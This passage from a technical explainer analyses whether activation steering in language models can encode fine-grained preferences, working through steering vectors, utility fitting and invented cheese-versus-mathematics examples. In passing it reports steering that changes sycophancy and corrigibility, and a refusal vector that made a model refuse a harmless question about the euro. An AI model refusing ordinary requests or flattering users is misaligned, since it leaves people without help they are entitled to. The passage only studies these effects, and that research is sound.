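# Expressive limits of activation steering for encoding fine-grained preferences

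## Activation steering, preferences and levels of detail

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing a language model's behavior by editing its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while it runs. The model's weights don't change. In the simplest version, a researcher chooses one vector, multiplies it by a number and adds it to the activations at one layer. Such edits can make a model more flattering or more likely to refuse requests, and in some experiments they change which of two tasks it picks.

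Preferences can be broad or detailed. Someone who likes cheese usually likes some cheeses more than others. An edit to a model's activations can make it favour tasks about cheese over tasks about mathematics, but it is much less clear that the same edit can determine how the model ranks the cheese tasks. How much of that ranking an edit can determine depends on its mathematical form, the examples used to create it and how the researcher applies it.

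### The residual stream and the steering vector

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector called an embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads a linear projection of the stream and adds its result back to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

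Two features of this design make steering possible. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a researcher can add a vector in the same way. Anything added stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so an edit at layer 13 can reach every layer above.

The next problem is choosing which vector to add. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a prompt offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, with the two answers labelled A and B. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter for taking the money now, and the other ends with the letter for waiting. The researcher runs both copies, records the activations just after the answer, and subtracts one set from the other. The result should contain whatever separates the impatient answer from the patient one. It will also contain many irrelevant differences,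 such as the difference between the letters themselves, so the study uses 250 samples for each vector.

Contrastive activation addition, the best-known recipe, is this procedure with an average at the end. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, write it as

v = (1/|D|) Σ [ a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻) ]

where D is the set of questions, p is one question, c⁺ and c⁻ are the answers with and without the trait, and a(·) is the residual stream at the chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. The result is the average activation with the trait minus the average without it. To steer, the researcher replaces the residual stream h by

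h ← h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

Steering changes a model's behavior, but the effect varies by trait. Panickssery and colleagues steered Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat with strengths of −1, 0 and +1, and measured the average probability it gave to the answer that showed the trait. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept changes to oneself, the averages were 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83. For sycophancy they were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector made sycophantic answers slightly less likely on this test than no steering did. Larger strengths made free-form text worse, which limits how large α can be in practice.

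Persona vectors are the other common method. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher writes a definition of a trait, and a language model turns it into pairs of opposing prompts and a set of questions. The model under study answers every question under both prompts of each pair. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each response, subtracts one average from the other for each pair of responses, and takes the mean of the differences. In the paper, 5 prompt pairs and 100 questions yield 500 differences at each layer. The vector comes from whole written answers instead of a single letter, which helps it generalize to open-ended text.

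Both recipes sort their examples into two groups. An answer about the 10 dollars is either impatient or patient, and the data don't mark any impatient answer as a better example than another. Similarly, sorting examples by whether they involve writing about cheese wouldn't show how to rank different cheese tasks. This limit comes from the data rather than the form of the edit, since the same formula h + αv can use a vector from any other source, including one optimised by gradient descent on graded examples.

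### Where the vector goes

The formula doesn't specify which tokens receive the vector, and this choice matters a great deal for preferences. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every token position after the user's prompt. The vector and its strength are the same whatever the prompt contains, which is called fixed-vector steering. If the prompt offers two tasks, the edit doesn't distinguish between them, so any difference in its effect on the two must come from how the rest of the model responds.

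A researcher can also use token-localised steering, adding the vector only on the tokens that describe one option. In pairwise-choice experiments, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, added a vector over the text of one task and subtracted it over the text of the other. This can favour one cheese task over another, but the researcher has already decided which task to add the vector to.

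In a third arrangement, the vector goes in only when a condition holds. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use a second vector c, which they extract from examples of the kind of input they want to catch, and compute

h ← h + f(h) · αv, with f(h) = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f(h) = 0 otherwise.

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, sim is cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way), and θ is a threshold. Once an input passes the test, the vector stays on for the rest of the generation. When the researchers added a refusal vector to a small Qwen model unconditionally, it refused even to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition, it answered that question and still refused a harmful one. This is input-dependent steering because the size of the edit depends on the current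 activations, but it is a crude on-off kind, since every input that passes the test gets the same vector.

### Measuring what a model prefers

In this literature, a model prefers x to y if it picks x more often than y when offered the two many times, and if its choices across many such pairs are consistent enough to summarise on a single scale. The measurement does not require the model to feel anything about either option.

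The usual method comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They show a model two short descriptions of states of the world, ask which it would prefer, and require the answer "A" or "B". In most of their experiments they run each prompt ten times, and they also repeat the question with the options swapped. Gilg and colleagues adapt the method by having the model choose which of two tasks to carry out, so the evidence is a choice with a consequence instead of a reported opinion.

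From the counts, both groups fit utilities, numbers whose differences predict the choices. The choice model is Thurstonian, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each option o a bell-shaped distribution of momentary value, with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and the model picks whichever option happens to come out higher. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

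where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The mean μ(o) is what people usually call the utility of the option.

Suppose two tasks have utilities 1.0 and 0.6, and both variances are 0.5. The square root of the summed variances is 1, the difference in utility is 0.4, and Φ(0.4) is about 0.66. If asked twenty times, the model should pick the first task about thirteen times. That result alone is weak evidence, since a model with no preference would pick the first task thirteen or more times in roughly one run out of eight. The fit gets its precision by pooling these results with comparisons between each task and many others. Mazeika and colleagues focus their queries on the most informative pairs, which are those whose fitted utilities are close together and whose tasks have been compared few times so far.

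The utility scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every utility leaves all the predicted choices the same, and so does doubling every mean and standard deviation. As Gilg and colleagues note, each fit is therefore determined only up to an affine transform (a shift and a stretch). A claim that steering "raised the utility of cheese" is meaningful only in comparison with another option whose utility it did not raise, or raised less.

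Another problem is that some models, when the options are close, answer "A" (or "B") whichever option is in that position. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which is fitted as equal utility. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is the right interpretation and that the habit is how a model expresses indifference when it must choose. They found that utilities fitted after averaging predict held-out choices markedly better. That supports averaging as a procedure, but it is weaker evidence that the model has no preference in those cases, since a small preference combined with a strong pull towards one letter would look much the same. The ambiguity matters most for close comparisons, and tasks within one topic will often be close.

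### Six tasks

The following set of tasks is invented and small enough to calculate with. The idea of using cheese comes from Gilg and colleagues, who tested prompts telling a model that it adores or hates cheese.

| Label | Task | Topic | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Write a tasting note for an aged Gouda | Cheese | 1.0 |
| C2 | Explain how rennet curdles milk | Cheese | 0.6 |
| C3 | List ten cheeses in alphabetical order | Cheese | 0.2 |
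| M1 | Prove that the square root of 2 is irrational | Mathematics | 0.9 |
| M2 | Solve a quadratic equation | Mathematics | 0.5 |
| M3 | Add up a column of twenty numbers | Mathematics | 0.1 |

When every variance is 0.5, the model has almost no topic-level preference (a tendency to favour or avoid a whole class of options). Across the nine pairs that set a cheese task against a mathematics task, it picks cheese 54% of the time on average. Its within-topic rankings, which order options of the same class, are much stronger. It picks C1 over C3 with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%, and M1 over M3 just as often.

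Now suppose a researcher steers the model towards cheese and measures the utilities again, keeping the mathematics tasks as the fixed reference. The utilities of the three cheese tasks each rise by exactly 1.0, to 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2, and cheese now wins 84% of the mixed pairs. These three tasks form the steered region, the set of options that one intervention raises or lowers together. C1 still beats C2 with probability 0.66.

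A different intervention might have left C1 at 1.2, C2 at 1.6 and C3 at 2.0. These are the same three values in a different order, so cheese again wins exactly 84% of the mixed pairs. An experiment that counts only cheese against mathematics therefore cannot distinguish the two interventions, even though the first preserved the model's order of the cheese tasks and the second reversed it.

After steering towards cheese, the model may rank the cheese tasks in the same order as before. If C1 still comes first, a sensible ranking does not show that steering produced it. A convincing test needs a target order that differs from the original one, and it should check whether the vector or the researcher supplies that order. With token-localised steering, a researcher could add a large positive vector over the text of C3 and a negative one over the text of C1, and C3 would probably win. The ranking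 would then come from the researcher's choice of signs and tokens rather than from the vector itself.

A steered region need not match the topic labels either. Gilg and colleagues also used mathematics problems about cheese, which belong to both columns of the example. A vector made from texts that mention cheese may well raise the preference for such a problem as well as for C1, while a vector made from tasting notes may not.

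### Training as the alternative

The main alternative to steering is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it restricts the change to each weight matrix to a low-rank product of two thin matrices. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the answer marked preferred relative to the one marked rejected. Training data can include explicit rankings within a topic. For example, DPO pairs could mark an answer about Gouda as better than one about rennet. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on target choice probabilities.

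LoRA describes the form of a change, while DPO describes an objective and the data that go with it, so asking which technique gives finer control mixes different questions. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as a single kind of intervention. The categories also overlap in practice. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers used an extension of DPO to train a single steering vector on preference pairs, then added it at all input tokens of a Llama model. If a DPO-trained model shows a finer ranking than a model steered with a vector made from the averages of two piles of examples, the cause could be the larger space of possible weight changes or the richer data. Separating these causes requires using the same data for both methods, as Panickssery and colleagues did when they fine-tuned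 Llama 2 7B Chat on the multiple-choice questions from which they had made their vectors.

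## Theory: what adding one fixed vector can change

How much one vector can change depends on how the model represents the options. The two derivations below apply the same edit, h + αv, to two very simple representations. In the first, the vector can't reorder the options. In the second, it can push them towards any order the researcher chooses, but the push is the same for every prompt.

### Derivation one: a separate activation for each option

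Suppose the model holds a separate activation vector h_i for each option i and values the option at

value(i) = w·h_i

where w is a fixed direction and the dot product w·h_i measures how far h_i extends along it. If a researcher adds αv to every option, each value becomes

w·(h_i + αv) = w·h_i + α(w·v).

The extra term α(w·v) is the same for every option, so it doesn't change the differences between options or their order. The Thurstonian choice model depends only on those differences and on the variances, so the choice probabilities also stay the same if steering doesn't change the variances. This applies between topics as well as within them, so in this model, steering the whole prompt with a fixed vector can't reverse a preference for mathematics over cheese.

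To raise the cheese tasks relative to the others, the researcher has to add the vector only to the cheese tasks. With α(w·v) = 1, each cheese task rises by 1.0, as in the earlier six-task example. The lowest cheese task, now at 1.2, is above the highest mathematics task, at 0.9, but the order of the cheese tasks and the gaps between them do not change.

The vector v affects this calculation only through the number w·v. A vector built from ten thousand carefully graded cheese tasks would therefore have exactly the same effect here as a crude one with the same w·v. Using a different coefficient for each task would change the order, but then the ranking would come from whoever sets the coefficients.

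### Derivation two: one activation and many output tokens

Now suppose the prompt asks the model to name a cheese, and the options are the output tokens "Gouda", "Brie" and "Feta". There is only one activation vector h, at the last position. Each token a has its own output vector u_a, and its logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) is u_a·h, ignoring the normalisation that real models apply just before this step. The log-odds of a over b are the difference of the two logits, (u_a − u_b)·h. Steering changes them to

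(u_a − u_b)·(h + αv) = (u_a − u_b)·h + α(u_a − u_b)·v.

This time the extra term depends on the options, because each token has a different u even though the added vector is the same. It doesn't depend on h, so the change is the same for every prompt.

If the output vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some v produces any ranking. Stack the output vectors as the rows of a matrix U, and write down the amount t_a by which each logit should rise. The equation Uv = t then has a solution, for example

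v = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹t.

Adding one fixed vector can easily put three cheeses in any order when the model has a few thousand dimensions. But if there are many more options than dimensions, the output vectors can't all be linearly independent, and no added vector can produce some of the orders.

A fixed vector cannot adapt its shift to the context. Suppose that Gouda leads Feta by 1 in log-odds after a prompt about sandwiches, and Feta leads by 3 after a prompt about Greek salad. A vector that adds 2 in Gouda's favour increases Gouda's lead to 3 for the sandwich but leaves Feta ahead by 1 for the salad. Reversing both preferences would require a shift toward Gouda that is below −1 for the sandwich and above +3 for the salad, and no single shift satisfies both. At a high enough strength, the added ranking overrides the prompt and Gouda leads in every context.

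Pairwise tests with the answers "A" and "B" are a special case because the output tokens are the letters. A shift at this last step favours one letter, whichever task it labels, so it can't favour either task once results are averaged over both orders. If steering still changes which task the model picks after averaging, the change must happen earlier, while the two tasks still have separate activations.

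### The ranking inside a difference-of-means vector

Under derivation two, a vector can encode any ranking of tokens, but researchers rarely solve for such a vector and usually subtract one average activation from another instead. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse the effect of these difference vectors as α grows. Their toy model has the same linear output step, W(h + αv), where the rows of W are the output vectors.

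In their setup, each concept is a separate set of tokens and each context belongs to a single concept. A token z has probability a_z after a context from its own concept and a lower probability b_z after any other. The model fits these probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is the average activation over contexts from the target concept minus the average over contexts from outside it. The key quantity is

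M(z) = (1/q) log [ ∏ p(z | c_i) / ∏ p(z | c_j) ]

where the upper product runs over the q contexts in the target group and the lower one over the q contexts in the other group. M(z) is the average log-ratio of the token's probability in the two groups.

Since the model is perfectly trained, its logits equal the log-probabilities up to a constant for each context. Subtracting the averages therefore gives a vector that adds αM(z) to each token's logit, again up to a constant. For a token z in the target concept, M(z) = log(a_z/b_z), so steering multiplies its probability by (a_z/b_z)^α before rescaling.

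So this vector does rank the tokens within a topic, but by how distinctive they are of the topic, which may have little to do with what anyone wants. In an invented example, "milk" has probability 0.10 in cheese contexts and 0.02 elsewhere, a ratio of 5, while "rennet" has 0.02 and 0.0002, a ratio of 100. In a cheese context without steering, "milk" is five times as likely as "rennet". Steering at α = 1 multiplies each probability by its ratio, which gives weights of 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 and 0.02 × 100 = 2, so "rennet" is now four times as likely as "milk". The two are equally likely at an α of about 0.54. The researcher who sorted the texts into two piles never expressed a preference for rennet over milk.

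The same formula explains Taimeskhanov and colleagues' main theorem, that the probability of most tokens follows a "bump" as α increases, rising to a single peak and then falling. The log-probability of z changes at a rate equal to M(z) minus the average of M over the model's output distribution. An on-topic token's M starts above that average, so its probability rises at first. But steering shifts probability towards tokens with higher M, which raises the average until it exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. Off-target tokens peak before target tokens. The position of each peak also depends on the prompt, so no single α is best for all prompts.

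The total probability of the target concept rises smoothly with α, along an S-shaped curve, even while the probabilities of individual tokens within it rise and fall. An experimenter who measured only this total would see steady, predictable control and miss the changes in how those tokens rank.

The toy model also puts a price on steering. For small α, the model's average prediction error on its original training data rises by

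½ Σ_j π_j Var_j(M(Z)) α²

where π_j is the frequency of context j and Var_j is the variance of M over the tokens the model might produce there. A vector that gave every token the same M would cost nothing and do nothing. Any ranking it adds has a cost, and a steeper ranking costs more. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance, which is correct for this measure, but part of the measured loss is just the intended change, since the point of steering is to depart from the original distribution.

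The predictions were tested on eleven language models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters, and on 12 concepts including joy, evil, mathematics and coding. The steering vector for each concept was the average activation over 500 responses that showed it minus the average over 500 that didn't. The bumps appeared across models. At a very high strength (α = 200), a few tokens dominated, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The share of responses that a judge model labelled as showing the concept mostly followed the S-shaped curve, except where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text became incoherent.

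When the researchers steered at the final layer, the tokens with extreme M dominated at high strength, as the theory predicts. This generally did not happen when they steered at intermediate layers, where most steering is done. The toy model's arithmetic for milk and rennet is therefore a good guide only to the last step of the network.

### Why neither derivation is an impossibility proof

Both derivations assume that nothing nonlinear happens between the edit and the measurement. In a transformer a good deal does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits of a real transformer as

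y(α) = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

where h is the residual stream at the steered layer, LN is the final normalisation and R(α) collects everything else that the later layers add. Their toy model leaves out both LN and R(α). Either one is enough to break the derivations.

Normalisation layers rescale a vector to a standard length, apart from some learned adjustments. Suppose the activations for two cheese tasks are C1 = (3, 4) and C2 = (1, 2), and the model computes value as the component along w = (1, 0) after dividing each vector by its length. C1 scores 3/5 = 0.60 and C2 scores 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. Now suppose we add α(1, 0) to both activations.

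| α | C1 | C2 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | C1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | tie |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.83 | C2 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 1.000 | C2, barely |

Adding the same vector at the same strength reversed the order of two options in the same topic, which derivation one rules out. C2 started as the shorter vector, so the addition turned it further. At very high strength, the two options become almost identical. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole transformer: as α grows, the output approaches LN(v)Wᵀ, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

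Attention is a second route. At each position the model computes a score for every token j it could read from, (W_Q h)·(W_K h_j), where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Adding αv at every position puts several new terms into the score. Leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of position, all but one of them are the same for every j, and they cancel when the scores become weights. The one that remains is

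α(W_Q v)·(W_K h_j).

The effect on attention differs from token to token. If one task's text contains tokens that match W_Q v and the other's doesn't, the model will attend more to the first task, even though the researcher treated both alike. Fixed-vector steering could therefore favour cheese over mathematics, or one cheese over another, without anyone marking which tokens belong to which option.

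Gated layers are a third way for one fixed vector to affect options differently. In these layers, one computed quantity (the gate) multiplies another, so almost nothing gets through when the gate is near zero. A steering vector can raise the second quantity for every option but affect only the options whose gates are open. It may also open the gate for an option that was close to the threshold.

A fixed vector can therefore have effects that depend on the input. This dependence comes from the layers, so the researcher controls it only indirectly, by choosing v and α, whereas edits computed from the activations control it directly. The dependence is often unwelcome in practice. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, describes the puzzle that the same vector works on one sample and fails on the next. Whether anyone can find a v that uses these nonlinearities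 to produce a chosen ranking in a particular model is an empirical question that has to be answered by searching.

### One direction, several behaviors

John Hewitt of Columbia University has run that kind of search for writing behaviors instead of preferences. He was testing the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in activation space. If the hypothesis held strictly, a steering vector would have a meaning. For example, there would be a direction for cheese, and adding more of it would strengthen that concept in the model's activations.

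*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tests two more specific claims from a July 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Intensity as scaling" is the claim that a vector's length along a concept's direction represents how strongly that concept is present. "Composition as addition" is the claim that a model represents two concepts together as the sum of their vectors.

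In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single direction v₁ and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, so that each vector αᵢv₁ steers a model for a different task and only that task. One task is to write with negative sentiment, as judged by a language model, in response to requests such as one for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. Both experiments used gradient descent on the likelihood of the desired responses, with a KL penalty to limit how far the model's output distribution moves. They used common language models and common steering goals, so the results are not limited to toy networks.

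Some of this could happen even in the linear setting of derivation two. Suppose three tokens have starting logits of 0, −1 and −4, and each unit of α adds 0, 1 and 2 to them. The first token leads at α = 0, the second at α = 2 and the third at α = 4. Adding two vectors can also produce a new winner. Suppose the three logits start out equal, and one vector adds (3, 0, 2) to them while another adds (0, 3, 2). The first token wins with the first vector alone and the second token wins with the second, but together the vectors add (3, 3, 4) and the third token wins. So a change of winner doesn't by itself prove that the logits respond nonlinearly. But these examples depend on the starting logits of one prompt. A task like negative sentiment covers whole responses to many prompts, so the same coincidence would have to recur at token after token. Hewitt attributes the results to highly nonlinear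 processing of directions, which is the more plausible explanation.

One objection is that these vectors are artificial, because gradient descent will find strange points in activation space if the objective rewards them. A difference of averages taken from ordinary text might behave much better. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should state exactly what makes a vector natural. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show how ordinary vectors behave at ordinary strengths. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but the experiments show that linearity can't be assumed for any given direction.

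Artificial vectors are good enough for studying expressive limits. A single direction v in the edit h + αv can affect more than one concept, and at least one direction in a real model produces four behaviors. "The cheese vector" is therefore shorthand for a vector at a particular layer and over a tested range of strengths. Its effect on the cheese ranking at α = 1 is a poor guide to the ranking at α = 4. Adding a Gouda vector to a cheese vector may not produce a finer preference, and combining vectors also causes problems in writing tasks.

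Steering is also limited by the number of dimensions. In its ideal form, the linear hypothesis gives independent concepts orthogonal directions, so that moving along one leaves the others unchanged. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts can't stay orthogonal in two dimensions, so changing one must affect the others. If the three directions are spread evenly around a circle, each has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two, and moving 1 unit along any of them lowers the component along each of the others by 0.5. A model with a few thousand dimensions has the same problem with the far larger number of distinctions in human text. Directions for broad topics might still be well separated, but there are many more distinctions between kinds of cheese, or kinds of cheese task, and their directions can't all be orthogonal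 to the rest.

Crowding also affects the estimate of the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that even when a concept has a linear direction, a vector estimated from a finite set of contrasting examples may also pick up factors that occur alongside the concept. If the cheese texts often mention wine, the vector will probably partly represent wine. Steering with it could then rank a task about pairing cheese with wine above a task about rennet, which would look like a ranking within the topic of cheese.

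### Many vectors, one behavior

In Hewitt's first experiment, one direction produces several behaviors. Several directions can also produce the same behavior, which matters more for anyone trying to infer a preference from a steering vector that works.

Derivation one implies that if a vector v acts only through w·v, then any two vectors with the same w·v have the same effect. With w = (1, 0), the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) both add 1 to the value, although they point in largely opposite directions (their cosine is −0.6). In a 4,096-dimensional space, the vectors with a given w·v form a 4,095-dimensional hyperplane.

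Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For small α, the output logits o for a prompt x are approximately

o(x, v, α) ≈ o(x) + αJ(x)v

where J(x), the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each logit responds to a small change in each entry of the activations. If some vector v₀ satisfies J(x)v₀ = 0, the logits don't respond to it, and J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives another vector with the same effect, so there are infinitely many. In statistical terms the steering vector is non-identifiable, because no observation of the outputs could show which of them the researcher had used.

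The algebra is correct within the linear approximation, but exact equivalence requires strict conditions. A model has more output tokens than dimensions, so J(x) may have full rank. In that case, no nonzero v₀ satisfies the equation exactly, and the equivalence is only approximate. J(x) also changes with the prompt, so two vectors match on every prompt only if their difference lies in the null space (the set of directions mapped to zero) of every J(x).

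Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they made a vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, then altered it by adding a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. They compared the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts, using classifiers to score the text. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d over ten random vectors was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a version of the same work presented at ICLR 2026, reports that the altered vectors kept 95 to 100% of the original effect.

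A second test compared vectors made by two methods, the difference of averages and the direction along which the activations varied most. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the difference in trait scores never exceeded a d of about 0.25. The lowest cosine, −0.54, was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19. The example with (1, 2) and (1, −2) shows how vectors that point in such different directions can have similar effects on a score. The scores would also be similar if neither vector changed them much, and these effect sizes can't rule that out because they compare the two vectors only with each other.

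These results support a weaker conclusion than the one in the title. The main test always added a vector of length 1, which barely changes the edit if v is much longer. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94% of the activation space is inert, but they base this on how activations vary over 200 prompts. That many prompts can't reveal more than 200 active dimensions, and directions in which activations rarely vary may still affect later layers. They acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between low variation and having no effect. With 50 random directions, the average d for sentiment also crossed the paper's own threshold, at 0.27 in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen.

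The most informative test measured the logits directly, with an added vector as long as v itself. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness the figures were 113.1 and 118.2. The added vector therefore changed the outputs about as much as the original steering had. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that these shifts were smaller than the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length, by a ratio of 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. But a model that responded equally to all directions would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either is long. In Llama the ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which is some evidence that the perpendicular vectors had less effect there.

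The experiments show that many different vectors get nearly the same score on a given trait, even when they change the output in other ways. This makes it hard to infer a model's preferences from a vector. For example, if a vector makes a model choose cheese tasks, checking which cheeses the vector lies closest to may not reveal which cheeses the model prefers, because other vectors would also make it choose cheese tasks and may lie closest to different cheeses.

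*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tested whether steering vectors encode the concepts they are named after. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If a steering vector encodes a concept, the dictionary's entry for that concept should appear when the vector is broken down. Shukla tried this for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, with four steering methods at five layers. The matching entry was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The dictionary may partly explain this result, since its entries needn't be the units the model uses, but the result doesn't support naming a vector after the behavior it produces.

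Two different steering vectors can produce the same choices on a test for two reasons. They may differ only in a way that the later layers ignore on every prompt, in which case they produce the same choices everywhere and either one works equally well for control. Or they may match only on the tested options and produce different results on any others. In the linear setting of derivation two, testing six options fixes five differences in log-odds, which puts five constraints on v. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that leaves 4,091 directions free, so two vectors can match exactly on all six options and still put a seventh at opposite ends of the ranking.

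## Theory: input-dependent edits and weight updates

When a researcher adds the same vector everywhere, any difference in its effect on two options must come from the later layers. Input-dependent steering lets the edit itself differ between options. The table lists the main forms of edit, roughly in order of what they can compute. In it, h is the activation at the point of the edit.

| Edit | What it adds | What can vary with the input |
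|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | αv | Nothing |
| Scaling | γᵢhᵢ to each entry i | The amount added to each entry |
| Gated push | α(s·h)v | The amount added along one direction |
| Low-rank linear map | BAh | The amount and the direction, within r dimensions |
| Weight change | ΔWx, where x is the input to the matrix W | Depends on which matrix changes |

The order is approximate, because a single gated push can't scale thousands of entries separately, and it includes the fixed vector as a special case only if its gate has a constant term.

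### Scaling and gating

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that adding a constant vector ignores how activations vary between inputs. They instead choose at most 100 individual activation entries and replace each entry xᵢ with xᵢ + γᵢxᵢ, so a large entry changes more than a small one for the same γᵢ. The factor γᵢ is larger for entries that more consistently separate good examples from bad ones.

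In the earlier model, where an option's value is w·h, scaling changes how much each entry counts towards the value. Setting γ = −2 on every entry flips the sign of all the values and reverses the ranking, but it also flips the sign of everything else stored in those entries. Feng and colleagues intend their scaling to preserve the sign of each activation, which rules out this reversal.

A gated push is more selective. The vector s reads one quantity from the activation, and that quantity sets how far the edit pushes along v. Suppose the gate reads each cheese task's value (s = w), the vector v raises value by 1 per unit, and α = −2. Each task's value then changes by −2 times itself:

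- C1 goes from 1.0 to −1.0.
- C2 goes from 0.6 to −0.6.
- C3 goes from 0.2 to −0.2.

The order of the cheese tasks has reversed, which a fixed shift can't do in this model. Cheese has also fallen below mathematics, but a constant push of 2.2 along the same v fixes that. The three cheese tasks then end at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the reversed ranking from the six-task example. An on-off gate would not have reversed the order, because it gives all three the same push once they pass the threshold.

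The same gate would also reverse the mathematics tasks unless its reading on them is zero. Whether a linear gate can be that selective depends on the representation. If each activation held only the task's value and a 1 or 0 marking whether the task involves cheese, any linear gate that equals the value on all three cheese tasks would also equal it on the mathematics tasks. Real activations have thousands of entries, so the six tasks' activations can be linearly independent. If they are, s can be chosen to give any six readings, including 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 on the cheese tasks and 0 on the mathematics tasks.

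The choice of s also affects where the ranking comes from. Setting s = w reverses an order the model already has, while fitting s to six chosen readings imposes an order supplied by the researcher.

Gated edits are common inside language models. Each neuron in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token position separately, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains gated edits to imitate the effect of a prompt, estimating their strength from the activations at each token. These edits outperformed existing steering methods, but prompting remained better on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. The paper's explanation is that a rank-one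 edit cannot represent complex instructions.

### Low-rank maps and a case where translation fails

The sum of r gated pushes is BAh, where the rows of A are the gates and the columns of B are the directions. Low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT), one of the ReFT methods, trains this general kind of edit. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) contrasts LoReFT with a rank-one steering vector, which it compares to fine-tuning a single bias vector.

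*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* introduces a similar method, LoReSt, and uses a toy multi-label classification problem to show that adding a fixed vector can be insufficient. In an invented example with two labels, one input has activation (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and the classifier assigns label A when the first entry is larger and label B when the second is. Swapping the labels requires opposite shifts for the two inputs, as with the sandwich and the Greek salad, but a fixed vector shifts both the same way.

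A linear edit can swap the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). With u = (1, −1), replacing h by h − (u·h)u sends each to the other. One gate, u·h, is enough here because the two inputs differ along only one direction. Harder transformations may need several gates.

In the LoReSt experiments, the linear edit outperformed steering vectors when activation spaces were constrained or the task required a more complex transformation. On easy tasks it needed more data to match steering vectors, which is reasonable given that it has many more parameters to fit. The setup modelled only categorical features and included no language models, so the results support the argument about form but provide little evidence about preferences in a real model.

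### Fine-tuning as a change to activations

Changing a weight matrix W to W + ΔW adds ΔWx to its output for input x. A weight change is therefore also an input-dependent edit. In LoRA, ΔW = BA, so the edit is a low-rank linear function of x.

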